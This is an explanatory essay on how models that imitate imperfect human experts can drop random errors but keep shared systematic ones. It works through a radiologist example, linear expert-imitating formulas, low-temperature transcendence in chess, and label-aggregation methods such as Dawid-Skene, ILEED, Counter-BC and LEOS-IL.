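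Developers can also aim for correct answers instead of trying to match the person. Joshi and colleagues do this for questions with many acceptable answers, such as math problems with millions of valid written solutions, where a model does not need to reproduce one student's wording. Their method assumes that the developer can list the possible rules for what makes an answer correct, but it assumes nothing about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers. It guarantees a score close to the demonstrator's, so it is not a way to fix a bad demonstrator's mistakes.

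### One radiologist and 100 scans

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans, each either normal or abnormal. On 90 of them, the radiologist is right nine times in ten, and the mistakes fall at random. The other 10 show something the radiologist never learned to recognise and always misreads. On average, the radiologist gets 81 scans right.

The table shows how four models would do on the same scans. The last column compares each model's answers with a fresh reading by the radiologist.

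| Model | Correct answers | Matches with the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling copy | 81 | 83.8 |
| Most-likely-answer copy | 90 | 91 |
| Sampling copy with the 10 systematic errors corrected | 91 | 73.8 |
| Perfect reader | 100 | 81 |

The sampling copy makes as many mistakes as the radiologist, but its random mistakes usually fall on different scans. On each of the 90 scans without a systematic error, the two agree if both are right (0.9 × 0.9) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1), so the probability of a match is 0.82. That gives 73.8 expected matches, and the 10 scans that both always misread bring the total to 83.8. The most-likely-answer copy gets all 90 scans right and is expected to match the radiologist on 81 of them. It also repeats all 10 systematic errors, which brings its total to 91.

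The two middle rows are almost equally accurate, but the most-likely-answer copy matches the radiologist on about 17 more scans. Dropping the random errors raised the number of matches from 83.8 to 91, and correcting the systematic errors lowered it to 73.8. A developer who picks the model with the most matches will therefore favour models that drop a person's random errors and keep the systematic ones.

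Dividing by the radiologist's own consistency does not help. Two readings by the radiologist agree on 83.8 scans, so the normalised score would be 109% for the most-likely-answer copy and 97% for the perfect reader.

Always giving the person's most likely answer improves on the person only in the kinds of case where that answer is correct. If the radiologist were right on the 10 difficult scans four times in ten, the sampling copy would get 4 of them right and the most-likely-answer copy would get none, because the radiologist's more frequent answer is wrong. With enough such scans, the most-likely-answer copy does worse than the person overall. A radiologist who is right nine times in ten on 40 scans and four times in ten on 60 scans gets 60 right in total, while the most-likely-answer copy gets 40.

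The most favourable case is a person who either knows the answer or picks one uniformly at random. Zhang and colleagues prove that a copy of such a person can outperform them if the developer lowers its temperature, which makes the model choose its most likely answer more often. Suppose a radiologist who uses four grades guesses on 80% of readings and gives the right grade on the rest. The right grade then comes up 40% of the time and each wrong grade 20% of the time, so a perfectly trained copy that always gives its most likely answer would never make a mistake. Few people's errors are spread so evenly. A radiologist unsure about a moderate pneumonia is more likely to write "mild" than "normal".

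The amount of random error in the 100-scan example is realistic, and perhaps a little low. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists each read 65 lung CT scans twice and contradicted their own first reading on 11 to 21 of them (17–32%). The invented radiologist would do so on about 16%. The example's overall error rate of 19% is harder to check. Brady cites estimates of 3–5% for day-to-day work and about 30% for studies that look back at old images, some of which re-examine scans of patients later found to have cancer.

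In practice, a hospital's records usually contain only one reading of each scan, so a model has to use similar scans to estimate how often the radiologist errs. Suppose the radiologist always misreads scans with a certain faint shadow. If the shadow is visible in the model's input, a good enough model can learn the error. If the input is only a list of measurements that omits the shadow, the misreadings seem random, and a copy that always gives the most likely answer may drop them. The errors a copy keeps therefore depend on the person, the model's inputs and the patterns the model can express.

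### Formulas that imitate experts

Psychologists were building copies of individual experts long before neural networks became common. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), traces the idea to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, who suggested using formulas to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind". The formulas are linear models, which multiply each piece of information by a fixed weight and add up the results. The researcher chooses the weights that best predict the expert's judgements. A linear model always gives the same output for the same information, so it leaves out the random variation in the expert's judgements, much as a copy that always gives the most likely answer does.

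In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether such a formula could be more accurate than the expert it came from, even though it was built without information about which judgements were right. One of his examples is a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who has learned from experience which callers are most at risk, but is sometimes bored, tired or ill. A formula that applied the psychologist's strategy consistently should do better.

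Goldberg tested this on 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic. He fitted 11 weights to each psychologist's ratings without using the diagnoses. He then measured accuracy as the correlation with the diagnoses, which is 0 for ratings unrelated to the diagnoses and higher for more accurate ratings.

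The typical psychologist scored .28 and the typical formula .31. Of the 29 formulas, 86% were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated, and no psychologist was much more accurate than their own formula. Goldberg had fitted and tested these formulas on the same patients, which may have inflated their accuracy. When he fitted them to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the formulas were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

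Imitating the psychologists without their inconsistency gained .03. A formula fitted to the actual diagnoses reached .46 using the same 11 scores, so the gain closed only about a sixth of the gap between the typical psychologist and the best linear formula. The rest of the gap was due to the psychologists' weights, which the formulas copied. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about how much some piece of information matters, a simulation of them will reproduce it.

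Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave an accuracy of .35, and a formula fitted to this average did slightly worse, at .33. Averaging had already cancelled out most of the random variation, so the formula had little left to remove.

### The lens model equation

The lens model equation expresses a person's accuracy in terms of four numbers, and so predicts when a linear copy will beat the person:

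accuracy of the person = *G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

All four numbers come from fitting two linear formulas to the same recorded information, one to predict the truth and the other to predict the person's judgements.

- *R*ₑ is the correlation between the first formula's predictions and the truth, so it measures how much a linear formula could achieve with this information.
- *R*ₛ is the correlation between the second formula's predictions and the person's judgements. It is high if the person uses the information in a consistent and roughly linear way.
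- *G* is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It equals 1 if the person gives every piece of information the right relative weight.
- *C* is the correlation between what the first formula fails to explain about the truth and what the second fails to explain about the person. It is above 0 if the person knows something useful that the formulas leave out.

To derive the equation, we first rescale the truth and the judgements so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The truth is then *R*ₑ*u* + √(1 − *R*ₑ²)*e*, where *u* is the first formula's rescaled prediction and *e* is the rescaled remainder. Similarly, the judgement is *R*ₛ*v* + √(1 − *R*ₛ²)*f*, where *v* and *f* are the second formula's rescaled prediction and remainder. We then multiply the two expressions and take the average. The average of *uv* is *G*, and the average of *ef* is *C*. The other two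 products average to zero because fitting a linear formula leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with all the information in the formula.

The linear copy of the person outputs *v*, so its accuracy is *G* *R*ₑ. Suppose that *G* = 0.8, *R*ₑ = 0.7, *R*ₛ = 0.8 and *C* = 0. The person's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.448, and the copy's is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A linear model with the right weights would have an accuracy of 0.7. The copy removes the 0.112 loss caused by the person's inconsistency but keeps the 0.14 loss caused by the wrong weights.

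Now suppose that *C* = 0.3 and the other numbers stay the same. The second term adds 0.3 × 0.714 × 0.6, or about 0.129, which raises the person's accuracy to about 0.577. The copy's accuracy is still 0.56, so the person is more accurate. In this example, the person is more accurate whenever *C* is above about 0.26.

Real values are often less favourable to the person. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) combined 31 studies and found averages of .73 for *R*ₑ and .77 for *R*ₛ. It cites an average of only .08 for *C* from earlier research. The people's average accuracy was .39, and the copies' was .46.

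In Goldberg's study, *C* also averaged .08, which explains why the gain was so small. Removing everything the formula could not explain restored about .07 of accuracy that the typical psychologist had lost to inconsistency, but it also removed about .05 that came from real insight. The psychologists believed that unusual combinations of scores were important, and they may have been right about some of them.

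Researchers often call *R*ₛ "consistency", which is slightly misleading. A person could follow a complicated rule with perfect consistency and still have a low *R*ₛ if no linear formula captures that rule. A linear copy therefore also loses some systematic errors. For example, a formula that uses only measurements from the current scan cannot reproduce the gambler's fallacy in a radiologist's judgments, because the fallacy depends on the previous scans. A more flexible model that received the scans in order could learn it.

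### What the formula takes from the expert

The first explanation for these results was that a formula extracts an expert's policy from their erratic behaviour. Dawes had proposed this, but he came to doubt that the expert's particular weights contributed much. He and Corrigan compared formulas based on experts' weights with formulas that used random weights. They generated 10,000 random formulas for each task, deciding in advance only the direction of each effect, for example that better test scores predict better grades. They also tried giving every piece of information the same weight. The table shows how each type of formula correlated with the truth.

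| Task | Person | Copy of the person | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Students' grades, predicted by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Students' grades, predicted by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .54 |
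| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | .97 |

The copies beat the people in all five tasks. But random weights did at least as well as the copies in three tasks and nearly as well in the first, and equal weights did better than the copies in all five. On the whole, the people's opinions about which information mattered most were worse than having no opinion. The copies kept those opinions but still did better than the people because they applied the mediocre weights consistently, while the people applied them erratically.

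This is possible because linear formulas can work well even with large errors in their weights. If two pieces of information *X* and *Y* are unrelated and equally variable, the outputs of *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of .80, even though the first formula gives *Y* twice the weight of *X* and the second does the reverse. The exact weights matter much less than including the right information and giving each weight the right sign. Dawes argues that experts excel at choosing and describing the information but are bad at combining it.

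In a study by Einhorn, pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, described nine features of each biopsy and rated its overall severity. All the patients eventually died, and the overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long they survived. A formula that imitated the ratings predicted survival no better. But a formula that used the pathologists' descriptions and took its weights from the actual survival times did predict survival. The pathologists knew what to look for, but a copy of their overall ratings would have lost most of the value of that knowledge.

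A copy can also do badly because of how the researcher builds it. Dawes describes a study by Libby in which 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the firms on average and their copies about 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their copies. This seemed to be an exception to the usual result. Goldberg noticed that some of the ratios had a few extreme values, which distort a linear formula. After he rescaled the ratios and refitted the formulas, 72% of the copies beat the officers they imitated.

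### How the gain varies between fields

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks and 1,110 formulas. In this literature, "bootstrapping" usually means replacing a person with a formula that imitates them. On average, the formulas' correlation with the truth was .07 higher than the people's. By Kaufmann and Wittmann's count, the formulas did better in 42 of the 52 tasks, although six of the gains they list are .00 to two decimal places.

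| Field | Number of tasks | Average gain from using the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14 | .00 |
| Business | 10 | .02 |
| Education | 6 | .11 |
| Psychology | 9 | .14 |
| Other | 13 | .13 |

The evidence for these differences is weak, although they look large compared with the overall average. The 95% confidence intervals overlap considerably, running from −.10 to .12 for medicine and from −.05 to .33 for psychology. The high figure for psychology is due in large part to one study, in which eight students predicted other students' scores on an attitude scale and their copies did better than they did by about .7. For experts in psychology, the average gain was only .03.

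The average of zero for medicine combines gains and losses. Copies did better than nuclear medicine physicians at judging the probability of coronary artery disease (.07), but worse than general practitioners at deciding when to prescribe an antidepressant (−.05). Some of the largest losses came from a study of clinicians who estimated people's intelligence from inkblot tests, so the average is a poor guide to how well copies of radiologists would do.

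Copies of experts gained .03 on average, and copies of novices gained .12. The difference could be because experts are more consistent or know more that the formulas leave out. But only one study, on weather forecasting, compared experts and novices on the same tasks, and its gains were all zero. In the other studies, the two groups usually did different tasks.

Kaufmann and Wittmann also report a much larger gain of .23 after correcting for measurement error and other flaws in the studies. That figure seems to overstate the formulas' advantage, because it equals the difference between the formulas' corrected accuracy (.62) and the people's uncorrected accuracy (.39) in the earlier analysis by Kaufmann and colleagues. Correcting the people's accuracy as well raises it to .45, which would reduce the gain to .17. Even that is an estimate of the gain with better measurements, so the .07 is a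 better guide to what a developer would get from the data that researchers actually had.

### When the person has information the model lacks

Copies do worse than people when *C* is large enough, and the most obvious reason for a large *C* is that the person has information the model lacks. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) gives the example of medicine, where an algorithm typically works from the structured data in a patient's electronic record. A doctor can also draw on training, background knowledge and intuition that are hard to reproduce from such data. If this extra information is useful, training the algorithm further on the same records will not supply it.

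Extra information can also make people's decisions worse. Judges who decide whether to jail defendants before trial, for example, see them in court as well as reading the file. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, an earlier study by Kleinberg and other colleagues, tests whether this helps New York judges. It trains a model, called the predicted judge, to predict the judges' decisions from the file alone. The model gets no data on what defendants did after release, so it can beat the real judges only if they misuse what they see in court or are otherwise inconsistent.

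To compare the predicted judge with real judges, the researchers started with the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges, since they knew which of these people had later missed a court date. They then simulated jailing more of them, starting with those the predicted judge was most likely to jail, and compared the results with the decisions of stricter judges. The next most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants and reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. The predicted judge would have achieved the same reduction by jailing 4.7 points more defendants, and a 13.4% reduction by jailing 6.6 points more.

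Part of this advantage could have come from combining many judges' decisions, so the researchers built a separate model for each judge who had heard at least 5,000 cases. These single-judge copies also outperformed the real judges. The researchers concluded that details outside the file influenced the judges' decisions too much. The real judges were least predictable with high-risk defendants, jailing some and releasing others who looked equally dangerous in the file.

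This result depends on the ranking. The predicted judge ranked defendants by their probability of going to jail and jailed them from the top of the list down. A copy that sampled from those probabilities would have jailed a defendant with a 60% probability six times in ten, keeping much of the inconsistency that made the real judges worse.

The predicted judge achieved only about half the improvement of a model trained on defendants' actual behaviour. It removed much of the judges' inconsistency but kept their systematic misjudgements of the facts in the file.

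Correcting those misjudgements requires data on outcomes, which a person's inconsistency can help supply. Suppose a manager never hires applicants without a degree. The company's records cannot show how well such applicants would have worked, so a model trained on those records has no evidence against the manager's rule. If the manager occasionally hires one on a whim, the records will contain some evidence. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) models this process mathematically. In the model, an algorithm can remove the biases in past human decisions only if those decisions were noisy enough, though a small amount of noise can suffice. If the decisions were too consistent, the algorithm preserves the biases or makes them worse.

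## How pooling many people removes errors, and which errors remain

A model of one radiologist can drop that person's random errors but usually keeps the systematic ones. A model trained on many radiologists can also lose some systematic errors, because a film that one radiologist reliably misreads may be easy for another. A model trained only to imitate a group of experts can even score higher than the best of them, which Zhang and colleagues called "transcendence" in 2024.

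### From a mixture to a vote

Suppose that *k* experts answer the same questions equally often, and that the training data do not record who gave which answer. A perfectly trained model gives each answer its average probability across the experts:

π̄(*a* | *s*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ π(*a* | *s*, *i*)

If the model samples from these probabilities, its score is the average of the experts' scores, so it cannot beat the best expert. With three experts who are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, the model scores 70%.

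A model that always gives its most likely answer can avoid errors made by the people it imitates. In the invented example below, a film shows moderate pneumonia. Each radiologist grades it moderate 40% of the time and gives the same wrong grade the other 60%, but that wrong grade is different for each radiologist.

| | Normal | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
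| Radiologist B | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Radiologist C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If a model of any one radiologist always gave its most likely answer, it would misread this film every time. A pooled model of all three, used the same way, would always read it correctly, because the radiologists' right answers all fall on one grade while their wrong answers are spread over three. If C shared A's habit of writing "mild", mild and moderate would tie at a probability of 0.4. If B shared it too, the pooled model would always output "mild".

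Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote, though each person's vote is split between the grades according to their probabilities. If each radiologist cast a single vote for their favourite grade, "moderate" would get none.

In practice, developers get this effect by lowering the temperature from 1, where the model samples each answer according to its predicted probability, to nearly 0. Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperatures let a model beat the best expert if and only if always choosing the most likely answer would also beat that expert.

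The researchers tested this on chess, using games people played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained one model only on players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. They gave the models each game as a string of text, with no board, rules or player ratings. To rate the models, they had each one play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third model's rating did not exceed those of the players in its training data.

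Most of the improvement came from a few positions. The researchers took 100 games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and compared its low-temperature moves with those it would have sampled at a temperature of 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the lower temperature raised the model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the explanation that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and if they blunder in different ways, the reasonable move is still the most common.

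Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to improve in the same way because a player rated 1000 is like a noisy player rated 1500, but the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Stronger players' remaining weaknesses may be gaps in knowledge that most players at their level share. In support, they found that moves in the same position varied less in the data that included stronger players. But they could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which left out most of the middle game, and they had only three models to compare.

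The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from pooling. Lowering the temperature removes each player's occasional slips as well as the habits that differ between players, and separating the two effects would require models of single players. Zhang and colleagues add that they have evidence only that the mechanism removes errors, not that it finds solutions no human expert could have devised. That limit doesn't apply to AI systems that also learn in other ways.

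### Three ways to outperform the people in the data

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues call the voting effect "skill denoising" and distinguish it from two other ways a model can outperform its sources. They tested all three on invented facts about fictional people and places, so that the models could not already know the answers.

In the denoising experiment, each simulated expert knew a fixed share of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, a model that always gave its most likely answer got more than 80% right. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. A model trained on people who are usually wrong can still give mostly correct answers, as long as their wrong answers rarely coincide.

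Real people often share misconceptions about subjects they know little about, so the vote can go wrong. Skill selection, which is Abreu and colleagues' term for people writing more about subjects they understand, may still help. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, while a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the training examples in their own field, a model that samples from the mixture scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%. It beats both experts even without a low temperature, because most of the examples in each field come from the person who knows it better. If each instead wrote 80% of the examples in the other's field, the model would score 42%.

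For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that this kind of improvement requires

E[ (*r*ₐ − *r*_b)(*g*ₐ − *g*_b) ] > 0,

where *r* is an expert's average score on a question, *g* is the expert's share of the training examples about it, and E is the average over questions. In other words, the better expert on a question must also tend to be the one who says more about it. In their experiment, the simulated experts specialized in different topics and wrote less about facts they were likely to get wrong. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect even when each knew only 1% of the facts.

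Skill generalization means answering questions that none of the experts could answer. One person may know who founded a company and another where the founder was born, so a model trained on both could name the birthplace of the company's founder. After training on 80,000 examples, each combining facts from a single expert's field, a model answered 34% of questions that required combining facts from different fields, compared with 20% for a simple guessing method. When the model could write out the intermediate fact, its accuracy rose above 60%. The experiment did not test whether pooling removes errors, because Abreu and colleagues had the experts write only true statements.

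### Estimating each person's error rate

A vote counts everyone equally. If the data record who gave each answer, a model can learn to give some people's answers more weight than others', even if nobody knows the right answers. Beliaev and colleagues trace this idea to a 1979 paper by the statisticians Dawid and Skene, who estimated the error rates of individual annotators using expectation maximization, which alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating how reliable each person is.

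Suppose five doctors say whether six films show pneumonia (+) or not (−):

| Doctor | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 | Film 5 | Film 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | − | + | − | + | + |
| B | + | − | + | − | + | + |
| C | − | + | + | − | + | − |
| D | + | − | − | + | + | − |
| E | − | − | + | − | − | − |
| Majority | + | − | + | − | + | − |

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that half of all films show pneumonia and that each doctor has a single error rate. The procedure then works as follows:

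1. Start with the majority answer for each film. Film 6 counts as negative, by three votes to two.
2. Compare each doctor with these answers. A and B match on five films out of six, and C, D and E on four.
3. Estimate the truth again, giving more weight to the more accurate doctors. A doctor who is right five times in six is five times as likely to give a right answer as a wrong one, and one who is right four times in six is twice as likely. For film 6, the odds of pneumonia are therefore 5 × 5 to 2 × 2 × 2. That is 25 to 8, or a probability of 76%, so the minority now wins.
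4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the estimates stop changing. In the next round, A and B appear to be right 93% of the time and the others 53–55%, which raises the probability for film 6 to 99%.

The procedure ends up treating A and B as always right and the other three as no better than a coin toss. Six films are far too few to justify that much confidence, but the method works the same way on thousands.

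Dawid and Skene's full method estimates a separate error rate for each combination of true and reported answer, so it can also correct a person's systematic errors. Suppose a doctor calls 60% of moderate films "mild" but only 30% of mild ones, and calls the rest of the mild ones "normal". The doctor's answers are still useful because the bias is predictable. If mild and moderate films are equally common, a film this doctor calls "mild" is twice as likely to be moderate as mild.

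All this assumes that each film has one correct label, which is doubtful for some annotation tasks, and that once we know the correct label, one person's errors don't help predict anyone else's. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, note that methods of this kind depend on such independence when they infer reliability from agreement. In the table, the procedure rates A and B as reliable because they always agree. But if A and B learned the same mistakes from the same teacher, their agreement would be much weaker evidence. C, D and E might then be right about film 6, in which case the procedure would have replaced the majority's correct label with an error that A and B share.

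### Skill that varies with the situation

Beliaev and colleagues extended this approach from labels to actions, with a method called ILEED. This is the model, introduced earlier, that gives each person a level of expertise in each situation. The exact formula for that level is

ρ(*s*, *i*) = σ( *f*(*s*) · ωᵢ )

Here ωᵢ lists person *i*'s skills, *f*(*s*) says how much situation *s* depends on each skill, and the dot multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. When there is a fixed set of |*A*| possible actions, the person's behaviour is

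π(*a* | *s*, *i*) = ρ(*s*, *i*) π*(*a* | *s*) + (1 − ρ(*s*, *i*)) / |*A*|

The first term is the ideal policy π*, weighted by the person's expertise, and the second is a random choice among all the actions. For example, suppose there are four actions and the ideal policy always chooses the first. A person with expertise 0.6 then chooses the first action with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

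ILEED learns the ideal policy and each person's expertise together, adjusting both to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. After training, the developer uses only the ideal policy. If ILEED gave everyone an expertise of 1, it would be ordinary behavioural cloning.

The same data can sometimes support more than one ideal policy. Suppose everybody chooses the first action 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time. The ideal policy could be to always choose the first action, if everyone has an expertise of 0.6, or to mix the actions in those proportions, if everyone is a perfect expert. Collecting more data of the same kind would not show which is correct.

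Beliaev and colleagues prove that the ideal policy is identifiable under certain conditions. Their proof assumes that the descriptions *f*(*s*) are known and that each situation's description is a weighted sum of the descriptions of others, so a person's expertise in one situation is tied to their expertise elsewhere. A wrong ideal policy could fit only if everyone's expertise could be rescaled in several situations without breaking these ties for any person. The conditions rule out any such rescaling. Each additional demonstrator makes one less likely, because it has to work for that person too. If every situation required its own unrelated skill, expertise in each one could be adjusted freely, and the ambiguity would remain.

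ILEED outperformed the methods it was compared with in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average. Its largest gains came when most of the demonstrators were very bad. In a simulated obstacle course with one competent demonstrator and nine who acted almost at random, behavioural cloning earned an average reward of 0.18 and ILEED earned 0.91, out of a maximum of about 1. The gains were smaller when the demonstrators were six real people who controlled a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Across seven combinations of better and worse operators, the best competing imitation method succeeded 61.6% of the time on average, and ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time. When the data included all the operators, both methods succeeded 78% of the time.

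Beliaev and colleagues also checked ILEED's estimates of expertise against chess ratings. They divided Lichess players into five groups by rating and gave ILEED their endgames without the ratings. ILEED put the groups in the correct order, although its estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933 and the top two groups were almost tied.

There is less evidence for letting skill depend on the situation. Three of the four experiments gave each person a single level of expertise, because letting it vary by situation did not improve the results. In the fourth, three simulated demonstrators each mastered one of three tasks and acted almost at random in the other two. ILEED scored 0.70 and the best demonstrator scored 0.44, so ILEED had combined the demonstrators' strengths. But when the demonstrators acted well half the time outside their specialities, ILEED scored 0.86, below the best demonstrator's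 0.90.

### Mistakes that are not random

Most human mistakes are close to the right action rather than random. A driver who turns the wheel badly, for example, usually turns it slightly too far. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) presents a method based on this pattern, and the method doesn't require knowing who gave each demonstration.

The Counter-BC method treats every action within a distance Δ of the recorded one as something the person might have meant to do. Suppose that in three almost identical situations, someone turns the wheel by 8, 10 and 12 degrees. If Δ is 3 degrees, a turn of 10 degrees is within that distance of all three, so the model can learn to turn by 10 degrees every time.

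For each recorded action, the penalty has two parts:

*H*(π̂) + *D*(π̂, π)

Here π is the model's policy, and π̂ is the same policy limited to actions within Δ of the recorded one, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. *H* is the entropy of π̂, which is low when π̂ puts most of its probability on one action. *D* measures how much π̂ differs from π, and equals −log of the probability that π puts on the allowed actions. The method therefore favours a policy that is confident but stays near what people did. If Δ is zero, only the recorded action is allowed and the penalty becomes that of behavioural cloning. If Δ covers every possible action, any confident policy gets a perfect score, even one unrelated to the data.

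Sagheb and Losey tested this on a robot arm that plays air hockey. Twenty people controlled it with a joystick for two minutes each, sometimes missing the puck or hitting it off-centre. The researchers then trained policies on samples from the pooled data and ran each method 50 times. Counter-BC hit the puck more often than behavioural cloning, ILEED and another method for noisy demonstrations. This was not a fair test of ILEED, since the researchers did not give it labels showing who gave each demonstration. The comparison with behavioural cloning is more informative, because neither it nor Counter-BC uses those labels.

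The main difficulty is choosing Δ. In simulations with real people's demonstrations, performance improved at first as Δ increased, then got worse because the model began to smooth away details of the task. If Δ is too large, the model can do worse than behavioural cloning. Sagheb and Losey recommend starting with a low Δ, and they have no automatic way of choosing it.

Counter-BC can remove scatter around the action people intended, but not a consistent deviation from it. If everyone hits the puck slightly to the left of its centre, the simplest policy that stays close to the data also hits it to the left.

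*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses another kind of mistake that ILEED's model of random choices describes badly. It assumes that everyone's data mixes good behaviour with the same kind of bad behaviour, in different proportions. This might describe warehouse workers who all know the same unsafe shortcut, though some take it more often than others.

The LEOS-IL method first trains a classifier to predict which person produced each action. Suppose two people contribute the same amount of data, and 90% of the first person's actions are good but only 10% of the second's are. If *x* is the probability that a given action is good, the probability that it came from the first person is 0.9*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*), or 0.1 + 0.8*x*. So if the classifier gives a 74% probability that an action came from the first person, we can work out that *x* is 0.8.

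The proportions are also unknown at first, so the method alternates, much as Dawid and Skene's does. It starts with random proportions, uses them to decide which actions are good, counts each person's good actions to get new proportions, and repeats. If the proportions come out about equal, it starts again, because it only works when some people act well more often than others. Finally, a simulated robot practises with the scores as its reward.

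LEOS-IL did much better than ILEED in tests with six simulated demonstrators, whose share of good actions ranged from 10% to 90%. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, LEOS-IL earned a reward of about 6,085, against 1,428 for ILEED and 1,342 for behavioural cloning. The test helped LEOS-IL by letting it practise in the simulator, while the other two methods learned only from the recordings. It also helped that the researchers generated the demonstrations by mixing one good policy with one bad policy, which is exactly what LEOS-IL assumes.

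In this test, the sorting separated good from bad actions with over 99.9% accuracy on each task. It was less reliable when all six demonstrators behaved well only 5–15% of the time. On one task, only 43% of the actions it initially labelled good were good, although further training in the simulator raised this to 92%.

But LEOS-IL can also separate the good actions from the bad ones perfectly and still swap the labels. The data fit just as well if we swap every "good" and "bad" label and change a person's share from 90% to 10%. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to check five actions, and reverse all the labels if most of the five are wrong. Checking a single action worked about as well.

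### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

The doctors' table has the same ambiguity. It fits equally well whether A and B are always right or they are always wrong and every label should be reversed. Starting from the majority vote avoids this only by assuming that most people are right more often than not. That assumption seems reasonable in general, but it is false wherever most of them share a mistake.

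Numerical answers make the problem easy to see. Suppose three radiologists estimate what percentage of a lung is affected:

| Radiologist | Estimate | Error if the truth is 30 | Error if the truth is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | −10 | −20 |
| B | 25 | −5 | −15 |
| C | 30 | 0 | −10 |

Nothing in the estimates tells us which column of errors is correct. Li and Cai state the general argument in one line. Write person *j*'s answer to case *x* as

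*g*ⱼ(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + *e*ⱼ(*x*),

where *f* is the truth and *e*ⱼ is the person's error. Now add any function *h*(*x*) to the truth and subtract it from everyone's error. The two changes cancel, so every recorded answer stays the same. A training method receives identical data in both cases and must produce the same model, or the same range of models if it involves chance. If the model is right about the first version of the truth, it is wrong about the second.

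Adding more people or more films doesn't help, because the same substitution works for all of them. The shift *h* can also be zero almost everywhere. If all radiologists underestimate the damage only on films with a certain faint shadow, we can choose an *h* that changes the truth on just those films, and the error still can't be detected.

The disagreements do contain some information. The difference between two people's answers is *e*ⱼ − *e*ₖ, which does not involve the truth. We can see that C's estimates are 10 points higher than A's and, over many films, who is erratic. But an error that everyone shares equally cancels out, so we cannot detect it from the differences. Averaging the estimates does not remove it either, because a weighted average of estimates that are all 10 points too low is still 10 points too low.

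The methods above get around this argument only by adding assumptions. ILEED assumes that errors are random choices, so it has no basis for classifying a wrong move as an error if everyone makes it. LEOS-IL can detect bad behaviour that everyone shares, but only if some people do it more often than others. If everyone took the unsafe shortcut equally often, one person's data would be indistinguishable from another's.

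Li and Cai prove that the missing information can reverse practical decisions. They consider a developer training a model on a weighted mixture of answers from two imperfect supervisors. They construct two possible truths, and the supervisors' answers are exactly the same under either one. In the first case, the best mixture gives the first supervisor a weight of 5/8 and the second 3/8. In the second case, these weights are reversed. Without trusted labels, no method can do well in both cases, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

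### What a few trusted labels add

A trusted label is an answer that we have good reason to think is correct without relying on the people we are imitating. If a reliable CT measurement shows that 40% of the lung in the table is affected, we can rule out 30% as the true figure.

A developer may need only a few trusted measurements, because the model can still learn mostly from ordinary labels. Suppose radiologists underestimate the damage by the same amount on average, but the gap between their average estimate and a trusted measurement varies from film to film with a standard deviation of 8 points. Sixteen trusted measurements would then give the average gap with a standard error of 2 points (8/√16). The developer could use them to correct a 10-point error on thousands of films, though sixteen examples would be far too few to train a model to read films.

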